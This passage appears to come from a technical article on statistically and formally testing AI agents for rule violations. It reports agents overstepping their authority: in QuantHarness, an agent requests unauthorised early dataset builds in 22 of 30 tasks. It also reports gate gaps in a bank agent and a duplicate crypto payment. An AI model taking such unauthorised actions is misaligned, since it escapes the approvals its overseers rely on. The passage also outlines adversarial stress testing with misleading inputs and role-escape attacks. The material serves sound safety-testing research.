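A developer who saw no violations in 10,000 runs and treated them all as independent would calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate, about one thirty-third of the true rate. With only ten randomly chosen tasks, the data support the much weaker claim that, at 95% confidence, no more than 26% of tasks have a violation probability high enough to show up in 1,000 runs.

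Repeating tasks is more useful when every task has the same small probability of a violation, because a repeat is then as informative as a run on a new task. Repeats also help once a task is known to create an opportunity for a violation, because they show how often the agent commits it.

### The cost of a run

Blando and colleagues compared running times for the 20 runs that their analysis of the neighbourhood simulation needed. The runs took about 2 seconds in total with rule-based residents and 8,917 seconds, almost two and a half hours, when one resident used a language model. Each language-model run made 61 calls to the model, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

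At these speeds, 10,000 runs done one after another would take about 17 minutes without the model and 52 days with it. The ratio depends on the hardware and on how much other work the simulation does. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing.

A smaller model may not solve the problem, because it can behave differently. Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the same model on simple tasks, such as calling the right tool for each of three neighbours. The two larger models made no mistakes. The smallest sometimes called the wrong tool or made too few calls, and the second smallest stopped responding properly on the three-neighbour task. Three runs of each task per role were enough to rule out the smaller models for the full simulation.

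The price per run also varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. The experiments for AgentAssay itself cost 227 dollars for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. At these prices, 10,000 runs would cost between about 300 and 150,000 dollars.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

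AgentAssay reduces the number of runs needed by adjusting it to the evidence. Its verdict is "pass" only if the whole confidence interval for the agent's pass rate is at or above the required rate, "fail" only if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Under this rule, an agent can never pass a test of an invariant, because the required rate is 100% and the lower end of the interval is always below 100%. The verdict is "inconclusive" until the first violation and "fail" after it. With a required rate of 99.9%, the agent can pass after 3,838 clean runs.

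The main reduction in the number of runs comes from a sequential test. In Bhardwaj's example, the developer wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, and a test of fixed size needs 109 runs. The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the sequential test, about half as many, whichever rate is true. The paper lists 52 runs for the better agent and 34 for the worse one, but the 34 does not match its formula. In its experiments, the paper reports a larger reduction of 78%.

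AgentAssay can also compare summaries of whole trajectories, such as which tools the agent used, instead of only passes and failures. This uses more information from each run, so it can detect a change in behaviour with fewer runs. But the change may be harmless, and a new violation may barely alter the summary.

Another feature requires fewer runs for agents whose behaviour varies little. This is sensible for detecting a general decline in quality but risky for testing invariants, because an agent can behave almost identically in 50 runs and still violate a rule once in 1,000. Under the rule of three, excluding that rate takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, however consistent the agent appears.

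Reusing saved trajectories is safer. A developer who writes a better checker can run it on all the old trajectories without calling the model again. However, those trajectories cannot show what the agent would do if its prompt or tools changed.

### Opportunity, choice and escape

Creating the exposure deliberately is another way to learn more from each run. Mao and colleagues did this with QuantHarness, their governance layer for agents that develop trading strategies. They used 30 tasks and one language model, GPT-5.5, at temperature zero.

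In the main test, the agent could start building a dataset before the dataset's plan was approved. Starting early would allow work to continue during the review, while waiting would delay it by one simulated scheduling cycle. The agent could complete the task either way, and it received no instruction to start early. It asked to start early in 22 of the 30 tasks (73%, exact 95% confidence interval 54% to 88%).

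The researchers then replayed each of the 22 requests with QuantHarness's check on and with it off. They counted a request as an escape only if it left an unauthorised file on disk. The check blocked all 22 requests, and all 22 created files when it was off.

The trials also tested two other controls. One gives the agent only the currently accepted information instead of the full history, which includes rejected versions. The other checks that the strategy the system finally saves is the approved one. The table gives exact two-sided 95% intervals, so when the observed count is zero, their upper ends are slightly higher than the one-sided bounds used earlier.

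| Escape | Control on | Control off |
|---|---|---|
| Early request created a file | 0 of 22 (0% to 15.4%) | 22 of 22 (84.6% to 100%) |
| Agent used outdated or rejected information | 0 of 30 (0% to 11.6%) | 11 of 30 (19.9% to 56.1%) |
| System saved a strategy that had changed after approval | 0 of 14 (0% to 23.2%) | 14 of 14 (76.8% to 100%) |

The replay is the strongest part of the design. Because the requests were identical, the check must have caused the difference between 0 and 22. If the agent had made new choices in each condition, chance variation in its behaviour could have contributed.

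The interval up to 15.4% is less informative because it treats the 22 requests as independent opportunities for the check to fail, when all of them tested the same rule in the same situation. If the code handles that situation correctly, more requests of the same kind will add little. These requests also would not reveal a fault in how the code handles withdrawn approvals.

Replay works only when a control acts after the agent has proposed something. The information control changes what the agent reads, so Mao and colleagues had to run the agent separately in each condition. The result is still convincing because outcomes were better with the control in all 11 tasks where they differed. If the control had no effect, a split that one-sided in either direction would happen only about once in 1,000 experiments.

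In the third test, the researchers added the same harmless comment to 14 strategies after approval and left 16 unchanged. The control blocked all 14 changed strategies and accepted all 16 unchanged ones. Because the agent made no choices in this test, the result shows how the software behaves but not how often an agent would change an approved strategy.

Ordinary runs would have revealed none of this, because without a deliberate temptation the agent committed no unauthorised act in 30 runs with the normal controls on actions or in 30 runs with weaker ones. The weaker controls reduced correctly completed tasks from 30 to 23, partly because the agent also lost guidance about which tools to use.

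The 73% comes from one model in a scenario that rewarded early action, on 30 tasks that the researchers selected for variety, so it is not a reliable estimate of the agent's usual rate of unauthorised requests. Each replay ends with the gate's decision, so it does not show whether the agent would look for another route after a refusal.

### The same safeguards with four models

A test with a single model can make a set of safeguards look very effective or almost useless. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that moves cryptocurrency. The agent's software enforces seven invariants. For example, it must show the user the exact transaction before signing it, check the balance, and confirm that a payment failed before retrying it.

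Yin tested the agent with four language models on 60 prompts designed to trigger known failures. A response passed if it had the expected outcome. Where the agent was not supposed to complete the transaction, a refusal, a preview or a request for clarification also counted as a pass. The baseline used the same models and tools, but its instructions left out the main safeguards.

| Model | Pass rate with the full system | Pass rate of the baseline |
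|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 36.8% | 31.7% |

The improvement was more than 70 points for the first two models and about 3 for Gemini. The Gemini model declined to use a tool that moves money on 46 of the 60 baseline prompts, so the safeguards had little left to prevent. The GPT-5-nano result of 36.8% is much less certain because many sessions exceeded the time limit, leaving only 19 prompts and an exact confidence interval from 16% to 62%.

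Yin attributes the improvement to the safeguards, but the full system also let the agent receive results and continue. The baseline stopped after the model's first response and recorded whether the model had asked to use a tool that moves money. Some agents in the baseline might have changed course after seeing a balance or an error message, so the 70-point difference may overstate the effect of the safeguards. Yin acknowledges that the baseline measures stated intent rather than what would happen in a complete run.

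The variation between models is still important, because a developer who switches models has to measure the rate of attempts again.

Yin also switched off the invariants one at a time. Removing the balance check or the rule against claiming unconfirmed success changed the result by at most two prompts out of 60 for the three models with complete data. Claude passed one more prompt in each case. One reason is that the agent could look up the balance itself and see that it was too low. The lenient scoring also made small effects hard to detect.

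For the other five invariants, Yin used short test programs instead of language models. All the tests passed with the gates on. With the gates off, 5 to 8 of 20 tests passed for three of the invariants, and none of 20 passed for the other two. These tests show that the gates work on the inputs in the programs. Yin points out that the same author wrote the gates and the programs, so both may omit the same cases.

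### 108 real transactions

The same paper reports 108 operations with real money on eight blockchains and similar networks, including 35 trades, 27 transfers between blockchains and 16 currency swaps. Yin does not present this record as validation of the invariants, because it has no control group and no way to tell what would have happened without the invariants. The record does show that the system runs outside a simulator and that the failures it is meant to prevent occur in practice.

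The most serious failure happened on 30 April 2026. A scheduled agent was supposed to exchange 200 USDT, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, for bitcoin. The payment software reported that the exchange had failed, so the agent tried again. Both exchanges had gone through, three minutes apart, and the agent spent 400 USDT. Yin then added a rule that the agent must confirm that a payment did not go through before repeating it.

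The confirmation gate also failed. The tool expected a true-or-false value for whether the user had confirmed, but some software sent the word "false" as text. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the gate accepted an unconfirmed request. The written rule was correct, and a test that used only proper true-or-false values would have missed the error.

Yin also reports 89 runs by scheduled agents: 30 succeeded, 28 ended with a request for human help, 21 ended in an error and 10 stopped for safety reasons. The table includes 87 runs of the regular currency purchase, and Yin reports no duplicate payments among them. If these runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of duplicate payments would be 3.4%, but the relevant number of trials is smaller because only runs in which the agent was unsure whether a payment had gone through tested the retry rule. Yin does not count those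 runs separately.

The record contains little information about legitimate actions that the rules wrongly block. Yin treats the share of blocked runs as a minimum estimate of this error, reasoning that the scheduled agents are not attackers. But a rule can correctly stop an honest agent, for example when the wallet has too little money.

Readers cannot check the transactions because Yin withheld identifying details to protect the operator's privacy. The transactions also come from one operator, whose habits determined what the agent did. Yin notes that the list of incidents probably omits some early failures that resolved themselves.

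### A gate that some services never called

A gate can work correctly and still leave part of a system unprotected. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support that had to verify authorisation before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers. Its gate for deposit accounts was correct and had been tested by its developers, but services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records came later and never called the gate.

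Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, its open-source tool for generating tests from a written requirement. The requirement covered any sensitive customer record, so ASSERT produced conversations about all four services. It ran them against the agent and recorded the tool calls, which showed that some services returned data without checking authorisation. Tests of deposit accounts alone would have missed the gap, however many were run.

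The researchers then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original broke the rule in 8% of cases, a version with stricter instructions did so in 6%, and a version whose rule covered every service did so in 0%. If these percentages refer to all 72 prompts, they correspond to about six, four and zero violations. The difference between six and four is too small to show that the stricter instructions helped. Zero violations in 72 prompts gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the violation rate, but for a rule written in ordinary code, it matters more whether every service now passes through it.

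The published rule may have a similar gap. It reads a field called "risk_tier" from each record and treats a record without that field as standard. A new service that left out the field could therefore return a sensitive customer's data without triggering the rule. Another test with the same four services would not detect this.

Microsoft's second experiment concerned users who falsely claimed authority. No field in the record could identify these requests, so the gate used a language model to classify them. In 120 new cases, there were no violations with either this gate or a stricter prompt, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the violation rate for each. But the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% with the gate, the same rate as the original agent.

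Microsoft has an interest in these results because it develops both ASSERT and the control software that fixed the problems. The company says that the cases are synthetic and do not show how common such failures are in practice. The example is good evidence that generated scenarios can find this kind of gap, but Microsoft did not compare ASSERT with simpler methods. A developer might have found the same gap by listing every service that handles customer records and checking whether each one calls the gate.

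### When the judge makes mistakes

Many of these trials use a language model to decide whether a run broke a rule. Yin used Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which was also one of the four models under test, and applied fixed scoring rules to its classifications. In their tests of early requests and changed strategies, Mao and colleagues avoided relying on a model's judgement by checking for files and comparing their contents.

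Suppose a judge detects 80% of violating runs and never raises a false alarm. After n runs with no reports, dividing the rule-of-three bound on the violation probability p by this detection rate gives

p ≤ 3 / (0.8n) = 3.75 / n.

For 10,000 runs, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%. The developer can offset this modest increase with 25% more runs.

The 80% detection rate is an estimate. If the judge detected 40 of 50 known violations, the exact one-sided lower bound on that rate is 68%. The bound on p becomes about 4.4/n, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

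Running the judge twice helps only if its mistakes vary between runs. If they are independent, two runs would catch 96% of violations, and the bound would fall to about 3.1/n. But if the judge always misses the same 20%, a second run adds nothing. A developer can check whether the mistakes vary by running the judge several times on each known violation.

Suppose the judge also flags 1% of clean runs, and the true violation probability is 0.01%. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and detect, on average, less than one real violation. People would have to review every flagged run to tell which, if any, were real violations. If this judge flagged none of the 10,000 runs, the developer should suspect that it had stopped working.

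Bhardwaj handles a judge's randomness by treating the agent and judge as one random process. The confidence interval is then valid for how often the judge accepts the agent's work, which may differ from how often the agent follows the rule. More runs narrow the interval but do not remove this difference, so the developer still needs to test the judge on cases with known answers.

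## Searching for violations instead of sampling at random

A tester should draw runs in proportion to how often they occur in use when estimating how often an agent breaks a rule, but not when only trying to find a violation, because most ordinary runs carry almost no risk. Take again three services that each time out independently in 1% of runs, and suppose an unapproved payment goes out only when all three time out in the same run. A test then needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the tester makes each service time out in half of the runs, all three time out in one run in eight, and 23 runs are enough.

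The drawback of searching is that the share of failing runs no longer estimates the violation probability. In this example, one run in eight fails, but the violation probability is one in a million. *CART* (2026), a method that adapts its attacks to earlier results, found many failures in tool-using agents where replaying a fixed set of prompts found almost none. It describes its breakdown of failures by type as a map of vulnerabilities, not an estimate of how common they are in the real world.

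### Importance sampling

Importance sampling recovers the ordinary rate from a test that favours failures. Write p(y) for the probability of trajectory y in the test distribution, and q(y) for its probability in the distribution the tester actually draws from. Let V(y) be 1 if the trajectory violates the invariant and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the violation probability from n runs is

(1/n) × Σ V(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

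A trajectory that is 100 times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/100, so the estimates from many repeated suites average out to the true value. This only requires that q can produce every violating trajectory that p can.

In the timeout example, all three services fail with probability 0.01³ under p and 0.5³ under q, so every violating run has a weight of 0.000008. If 125 of 1,000 runs end in an unapproved payment, the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million runs to be as precise.

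The weight contains only the timeouts because the tester changed nothing else. A trajectory's full probability also includes the language model's choices and the tools' other responses, but these factors are the same in p and q, so they cancel. A tester can therefore use importance sampling on faults and tasks without knowing the model's probabilities.

The result can still be badly wrong. Suppose the gate has another defect, and a duplicated approval message also lets an unapproved payment through. Duplicates occur in 1 run out of 100,000, so the true violation probability is now 11 in a million. The tester doesn't know about the defect and leaves duplicates at their ordinary rate. A suite of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no duplicate. If it contains none, the estimate is still about one in a million, which is about 11 times too low, with a narrow 95% interval of roughly 0.84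 to 1.16 in a million.

The method remains unbiased only because a few suites give enormous overestimates. The tester has made runs without timeouts rarer than normal, so a run with a duplicate and no timeouts has a weight of about 7.8. One such run would raise the estimate to 0.8%. The true standard error is more than 3,000 times the reported one. Sampling from this q takes almost seven times as many runs as ordinary sampling to reach the same precision.

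Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the share of runs from q that violate the rule, the squared standard error, relative to the true probability, is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D measures how unevenly q favours violating trajectories. It is zero when they all have the same weight, as in the original timeout example. It is very large once the duplicates matter, but the tester cannot reliably estimate it from the runs because q rarely produces the trajectories that make it large. Yang and colleagues accept that the observed weights cannot certify coverage of trajectories nobody has observed. A standard error of zero after a clean suite is misleading for the same reason.

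A common precaution is to draw some runs from the ordinary distribution. If half are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, which prevents the enormous overestimates. However, 500 ordinary runs will still usually miss the duplicates, and for violations the tester has not thought of, they support only the rule-of-three bound of 0.6%.

### Changing the language model

Timeouts are easy to reweight because the tester sets their probabilities. If a violation depends on an unusual choice by the language model, the tester has to sample from a modified model that makes the choice more often. To compute the weight, the tester then needs the response's probability under each model, which is the product of its token probabilities under that model.

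Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for harmful answers to single questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made each model less safe by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from the modified model, and weighted the answers to match the original model's probabilities. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 of these answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

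The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary answers contained nothing harmful, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. For one request, the method estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, which is too small for 10,000 ordinary answers to confirm. For a paraphrase of that request, the estimate was 0.15%. Even a correct estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from other wordings.

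Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events against independently calculated probabilities. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it departed from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

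These methods are hard to apply to agents. With many commercial models, testers cannot access the model's parameters or the probability of every token it generates, including hidden reasoning. Importance weights also become unstable over long trajectories, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, and if the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction for each of only 100 tokens, the importance weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

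Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or move money as their motivation, but they tested text generation from fixed inputs with two small models. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but leave its use to future work. In that formula, the simulated user's probabilities cancel, and the tools' probabilities would also cancel for an agent, but the model's probabilities do not.

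### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester chooses a score that measures progress towards a violation and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the level at which the violation occurs. The violation probability is then

P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach the last level, given the one before).

A spending cap has a natural score, the amount committed so far. Suppose the cap is 100,000 euros, one run in ten reaches 60,000, and one in ten of those reaches 70,000. If one in ten of the remaining runs also reaches each next level, at 80,000, 90,000 and the cap, then one run in 100,000 breaks the rule. The tester starts 1,000 runs, saves those that reach 60,000, copies them to get back to 1,000, and continues from there. Repeating this at each level takes 5,000 runs, many of them shorter than a full run. In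 the ideal case, the standard error is about 21% of the true probability of a violation. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

The tester can set the levels from the sampled trajectories as the test runs. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which uses this method to price financial contracts, repeatedly discards the trajectories with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of higher-scoring ones. As *SCARCE* (2026) points out, each level then depends on the same samples that estimate its probability, so the estimate needs a confidence bound that accounts for this dependence.

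Splitting can work without the model's probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep a fixed number of partly written responses and give each a weight. At several points they sort the responses into groups by how promising they look, copy some and drop others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The original model writes all the text.

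For example, suppose a tester starts 100 runs with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first checkpoint 90 look routine and 10 look risky. The tester continues with 50 of each, so each routine run now has a weight of 0.018 and each risky one 0.002. If five risky runs and no routine ones end in a violation, the estimated probability of a violation is 5 × 0.002, or 1%. Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the runs. Poor grouping makes it less precise, and it will usually be too low if the runs that lead to violations looked routine and the tester dropped most of them.

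Finding a useful score is often the main difficulty. The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in a violation given its current state, but as Yang and colleagues observe, at the start of a run this is the probability the tester wants to estimate. For a rule about approvals, there is no obvious way to measure how close a run is to an unapproved payment. Liu and colleagues therefore used the model's internal activations as a guide, and *SCARCE* learns a score from a model's internal states. A tester without access to these has to build a score from the agent's visible actions.

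The tester also has to restart runs from the middle. For an agent, this means saving and restoring the history, databases, pending messages and clocks, which is practical in a simulation but not with a live bank. The restarted copies must then diverge. Some versions of splitting make random changes to each copy and accept them according to their probability, so they again need a probability model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did this with the internal activations of models with one, two or four layers. They didn't know the true distribution of activations, so they fitted an approximation, and its errors carry over to their estimates. Their method did avoid a common failure of earlier importance sampling, which often found no triggering input for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero.

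### Searches that learn from earlier runs

A tester who only needs to find a violation, not estimate its probability, can use the results of each run to guide the next. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the disturbances during a run, such as a delayed message or an outdated record. It receives a reward for bringing the system closer to a violation and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to violations. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of each disturbance's probability, given what came before, the violating sequence with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable one.

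Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any input that reaches new code or a new state and then makes small changes to it, so it needs no measure of how close an input came to a violation. Suppose a fault, like defect B, requires six particular events in a row, and the gate's code takes a new branch after each correct event. A fuzzer that keeps adding one random event to its best sequence finds each correct event in about ten attempts, so it reaches the fault in about 60. Trying random sequences of six events would take about a million attempts. If the code has no such branches, coverage doesn't show which partial sequences are correct, and the fuzzer has no advantage over random sampling.

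The framework of Paduraru and colleagues combines such searches with a cost limit. The tester writes each rule as a contract, a condition that code can check on a step or a whole trajectory. The search then looks for the cheapest schedule of disturbances δ that breaks a contract, within a budget B. The cost of a disturbance is

c₁ × (tokens changed) + c₂ × (faults triggered) + c₃ × (size of the change to a response).

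The disturbances include ambiguous instructions, slow services, misleading search results and untrusted notes in the agent's memory. The search can choose them at random, with an evolutionary algorithm, or with a learned policy that receives a summary of each step before choosing the next disturbance. A learned policy suits violations that need several stages, such as getting an agent to leave its assigned role and then exploiting the authority it has gained.

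When the search succeeds, it returns the schedule, the broken contract and the steps responsible. With these and the stored seed and tool outputs, developers can replay the failure and keep it as a regression test. Limiting the faults in a schedule helps with diagnosis, because a violation caused by one delayed approval is easier to understand than one caused by 30 simultaneous faults.

However, cost does not measure probability. With a cost of 1 per fault and 0.1 per token, delaying the approval service has a lower cost than adding a misleading email of 40 tokens, but the email may be much more common in practice. The learned search also penalises schedules whose results vary between replays. This favours failures that developers can reproduce, but it steers the search away from cases where an agent breaks the rule in one replay out of 50. The framework is only a design, so there is no evidence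 yet that its search finds more violations than random faults at the same cost.

### Found violations and failed searches

A violation refutes the invariant for the tested system, whichever method found it, because an invariant allows no exceptions, however rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) object that optimising for a failure can produce cases too rare ever to come up in practice. That is a good objection to using such cases as evidence about a rate, but it doesn't affect the refutation.

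The tester still has to confirm that the real system could produce the trajectory. If the test's mock approval service sends a message that the real one could never send, the resulting payment comes from a fault in the test. If a deliberately unsafe version of the model proposes the payment, the run shows that the gate fails to block it, but the original model may almost never propose it.

A tester can't infer a violation rate from a failed search without knowing the importance weights. After 10,000 clean runs from an adaptive search, the tester can't use the rule of three to bound the rate at 0.03%, because the runs depend on one another and come from a changing distribution. Most of the runs may have been variations of one harmless idea.

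If the weights are known, the tester can calculate bounds, but they differ between kinds of run. Suppose 10,000 runs with each service timing out half the time are all clean. About 1,250 of them had all three timeouts, so at 95% confidence no more than 0.24% of such runs lead to a violation. Because all three services time out together in only one ordinary run in a million, the probability of such a violation in an ordinary run is at most 2.4 in a billion. But only about 1,250 of the runs had no timeouts, so the bound for violations without timeouts is also about 0.24%, eight times weaker than after 10,000 ordinary runs. A tester who wants to find faults and also bound the ordinary rate should therefore run both a search and a separate random suite.

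### Forecasting from near misses

When tests produce no violation, a developer can still measure how close each one came and extrapolate. Jones and colleagues did this for single queries to language models. They gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be small but positive even if the query's one sampled answer was harmless.

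They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Their method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Under the assumed line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

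Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

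Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Measuring an agent's violations would usually require sampling too, which takes more compute, and each sample would be a full run instead of a single answer.

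The forecast depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data. It also requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as later ones and to include the kinds that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

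They also applied it to a simple multi-step agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts had about a 13% chance of including one, while a later set of 1,920 contained about three on average. The highest scores in most test sets therefore came from harmless layouts, and a line fitted to them could not predict the agent's performance in layouts with many traps.

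Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the agent so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In the grid, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When they also applied a correction learned from other sets of layouts, the error fell by a factor of 52 with their training and 26 with ordinary training. Their training needed many layouts with traps, so it would not help with a kind of failure that the developer has never seen.

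For a purchasing agent, this kind of forecast works better for attempts than for violations. A developer could estimate how likely the model is to propose an unapproved payment in each of 1,000 tasks and extrapolate to the worst task in 100,000. A gate made of ordinary code has no comparable trend to extrapolate, because it may block every unapproved payment in the tested tasks, with no near misses, and still allow one whenever an untested combination of events occurs.

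## Model checking and proof compared with stress testing

When a search finds no violation, the tester usually cannot say what it missed. Model checking removes this uncertainty by examining every reachable state, usually of a formal model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the software. A proof can cover infinitely many states. Both methods can show that an invariant always holds, which no number of clean runs can, but they show it for the model under its assumptions rather than for the running agent.

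### Searching every reachable state

TLC is a widely used model checker for models written in the specification language TLA+. *AgentRFC* (2026), which uses TLC to test the security of agent communication protocols, lists what a model contains: a condition that defines the initial states, a relation that defines the possible steps from one state to the next, and the invariants. The search itself is simple:

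1. List the initial states and check the invariant in each.
2. Take the first unexplored state on the list and apply every transition that is possible in it.
3. Check the invariant in each resulting state. If it fails, stop and return the path that led there.
4. Add any new states to the end of the list and return to step 2. If no unexplored states remain, the invariant holds in every reachable state.

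The checker explores states in the order it finds them, so it covers every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. This is called breadth-first search, and it ensures that the first violation found is one that takes the fewest possible steps to reach.

With defect B, the purchasing agent's gate wrongly allows a payment after *approve*, *change supplier*, *revoke*, *change quantity* and *check the budget* on consecutive steps. The model has to record whether an approval is in force and how many events of this sequence have just occurred in order.

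| Steps from the start | States reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | No approval, 0 events |
| 1 | Approval, 1 event |
| 2 | Approval, 2 events; approval, 0 events |
| 3 | No approval, 3 events |
| 4 | No approval, 4 events |
| 5 | No approval, 5 events |
| 6 | Unapproved payment |

Seven states come before the violation, and each has ten possible events, so the checker finds defect B after at most 70 transitions. This limit doesn't depend on how likely each event is. If *change quantity* occurred once in a million steps, a random suite would almost never contain the sequence, but the checker would still need at most 70 transitions.

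A model of the intended gate has two states, with and without an approval in force. The checker applies all 20 transitions, finds no unapproved payment and no further states, and stops. This result covers runs of 1,000 steps as well as 20, because a longer run can only revisit the same two states. The result has no confidence level because the checker didn't sample anything.

However, the search found defect B only because the model included it. A developer who models how the gate is meant to work will write the two-state version, which passes even if the code contains the defect. A difference like this between the verified model and the software that runs is a model-code gap.

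One way to avoid the gap is to search the code itself. The test software saves the gate's state, applies one event, restores the state and applies the next. Trying every sequence of up to six events this way takes about 1.1 million steps and is certain to find defect B. A random suite with a 95% chance of finding it takes about 4 million steps. But the test software can detect that two sequences have led to the same state only if it can read the gate's complete internal state. Otherwise, it never runs out of new sequences to try. Each additional event multiplies the work by ten, and covering all sequences of up to ten events would take 11 billion steps.

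*AgentRFC* connects model and code in another way, by replaying each violation that TLC finds in the model against a live implementation to see whether it occurs there too. The researchers check each of their 11 invariants separately, because TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation and miss the others. Replay can confirm that the implementation shares a fault with the model, but if TLC finds no violation, there is no path to replay.

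### Why the models are small

The number of states grows very quickly as a model gains detail. If the purchasing agent needs a separate approval for each supplier, 20 suppliers give about a million combinations of approvals, and 40 give about a trillion. Developers therefore check a bounded model, with a few agents, a few orders and a short history.

*Pramana* (2026), which presents a protocol for verifying the claims that agents make to one another, shows both sides of this compromise. The researchers checked three small models, with at most six audit-trail entries, and found no violations across 38,563 distinct states. They also tried a larger model with three claims, two agents and two verifiers, but ran out of computing resources after searching more than 166 million distinct states without finding a violation.

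The three small searches examined every reachable state. The larger search supports a weaker kind of claim because it never finished. It covers every run of that model only up to some length, and the first violation could occur one step later.

A model checker that completes its search can still miss a fault that occurs only beyond the model's bounds. Suppose a gate has room for two pending orders and forgets the oldest when a third arrives. The agent could then exceed its spending cap, but a model limited to two pending orders would never show this fault. *Anumati* (2026), which presents a consent protocol for agents, reports that TLC found no violations of the protocol's nine properties. It states that this result holds only for the chosen parameter values, and that covering all values would require an inductive proof.

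### Proof by induction

An inductive proof of an invariant has two parts. The first shows that the invariant holds in every initial state. The second shows that if it holds in a state, it still holds after any transition from that state. Together, they show that it holds at every step of a run of any length.

For example, let L be a spending cap and c the amount committed so far. The invariant is c ≤ L, and the gate executes an order for an amount x only if c + x ≤ L.

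- At the start, c = 0, so the invariant holds.
- An executed order changes c to c + x, which the gate has just checked is at most L.
- A cancellation lowers c, and every other event leaves it unchanged.

This covers every cap, every order size and any number of orders. A model checker that lists states one by one would have to limit all three.

The approval rule is harder to prove because an invariant can be true but too weak for the second part of the proof. Suppose the approval register is the official record, the gate checks its own copy, and the invariant is that no unapproved payment has executed. If the gate's copy shows an approval that the register lacks, the invariant still holds as long as no unapproved payment has executed yet, but the next payment breaks it. A correct system never reaches such a state, but the second part of the proof has to cover every state in which the invariant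 holds, reachable or not.

The usual remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, here both that no unapproved payment has executed and that the gate's copy shows an approval only when the register does. If *approve* and *revoke* each update both records in a single step, every transition preserves this invariant and the proof succeeds.

Defect A would make this proof fail. When a *revoke* immediately follows an *approve*, the gate's copy still shows the approval for one more step. The stronger invariant therefore fails at *revoke*, before any payment occurs, so the developer knows where to look. A proof can also fail when there is no defect, because the developer hasn't yet found a strong enough invariant.

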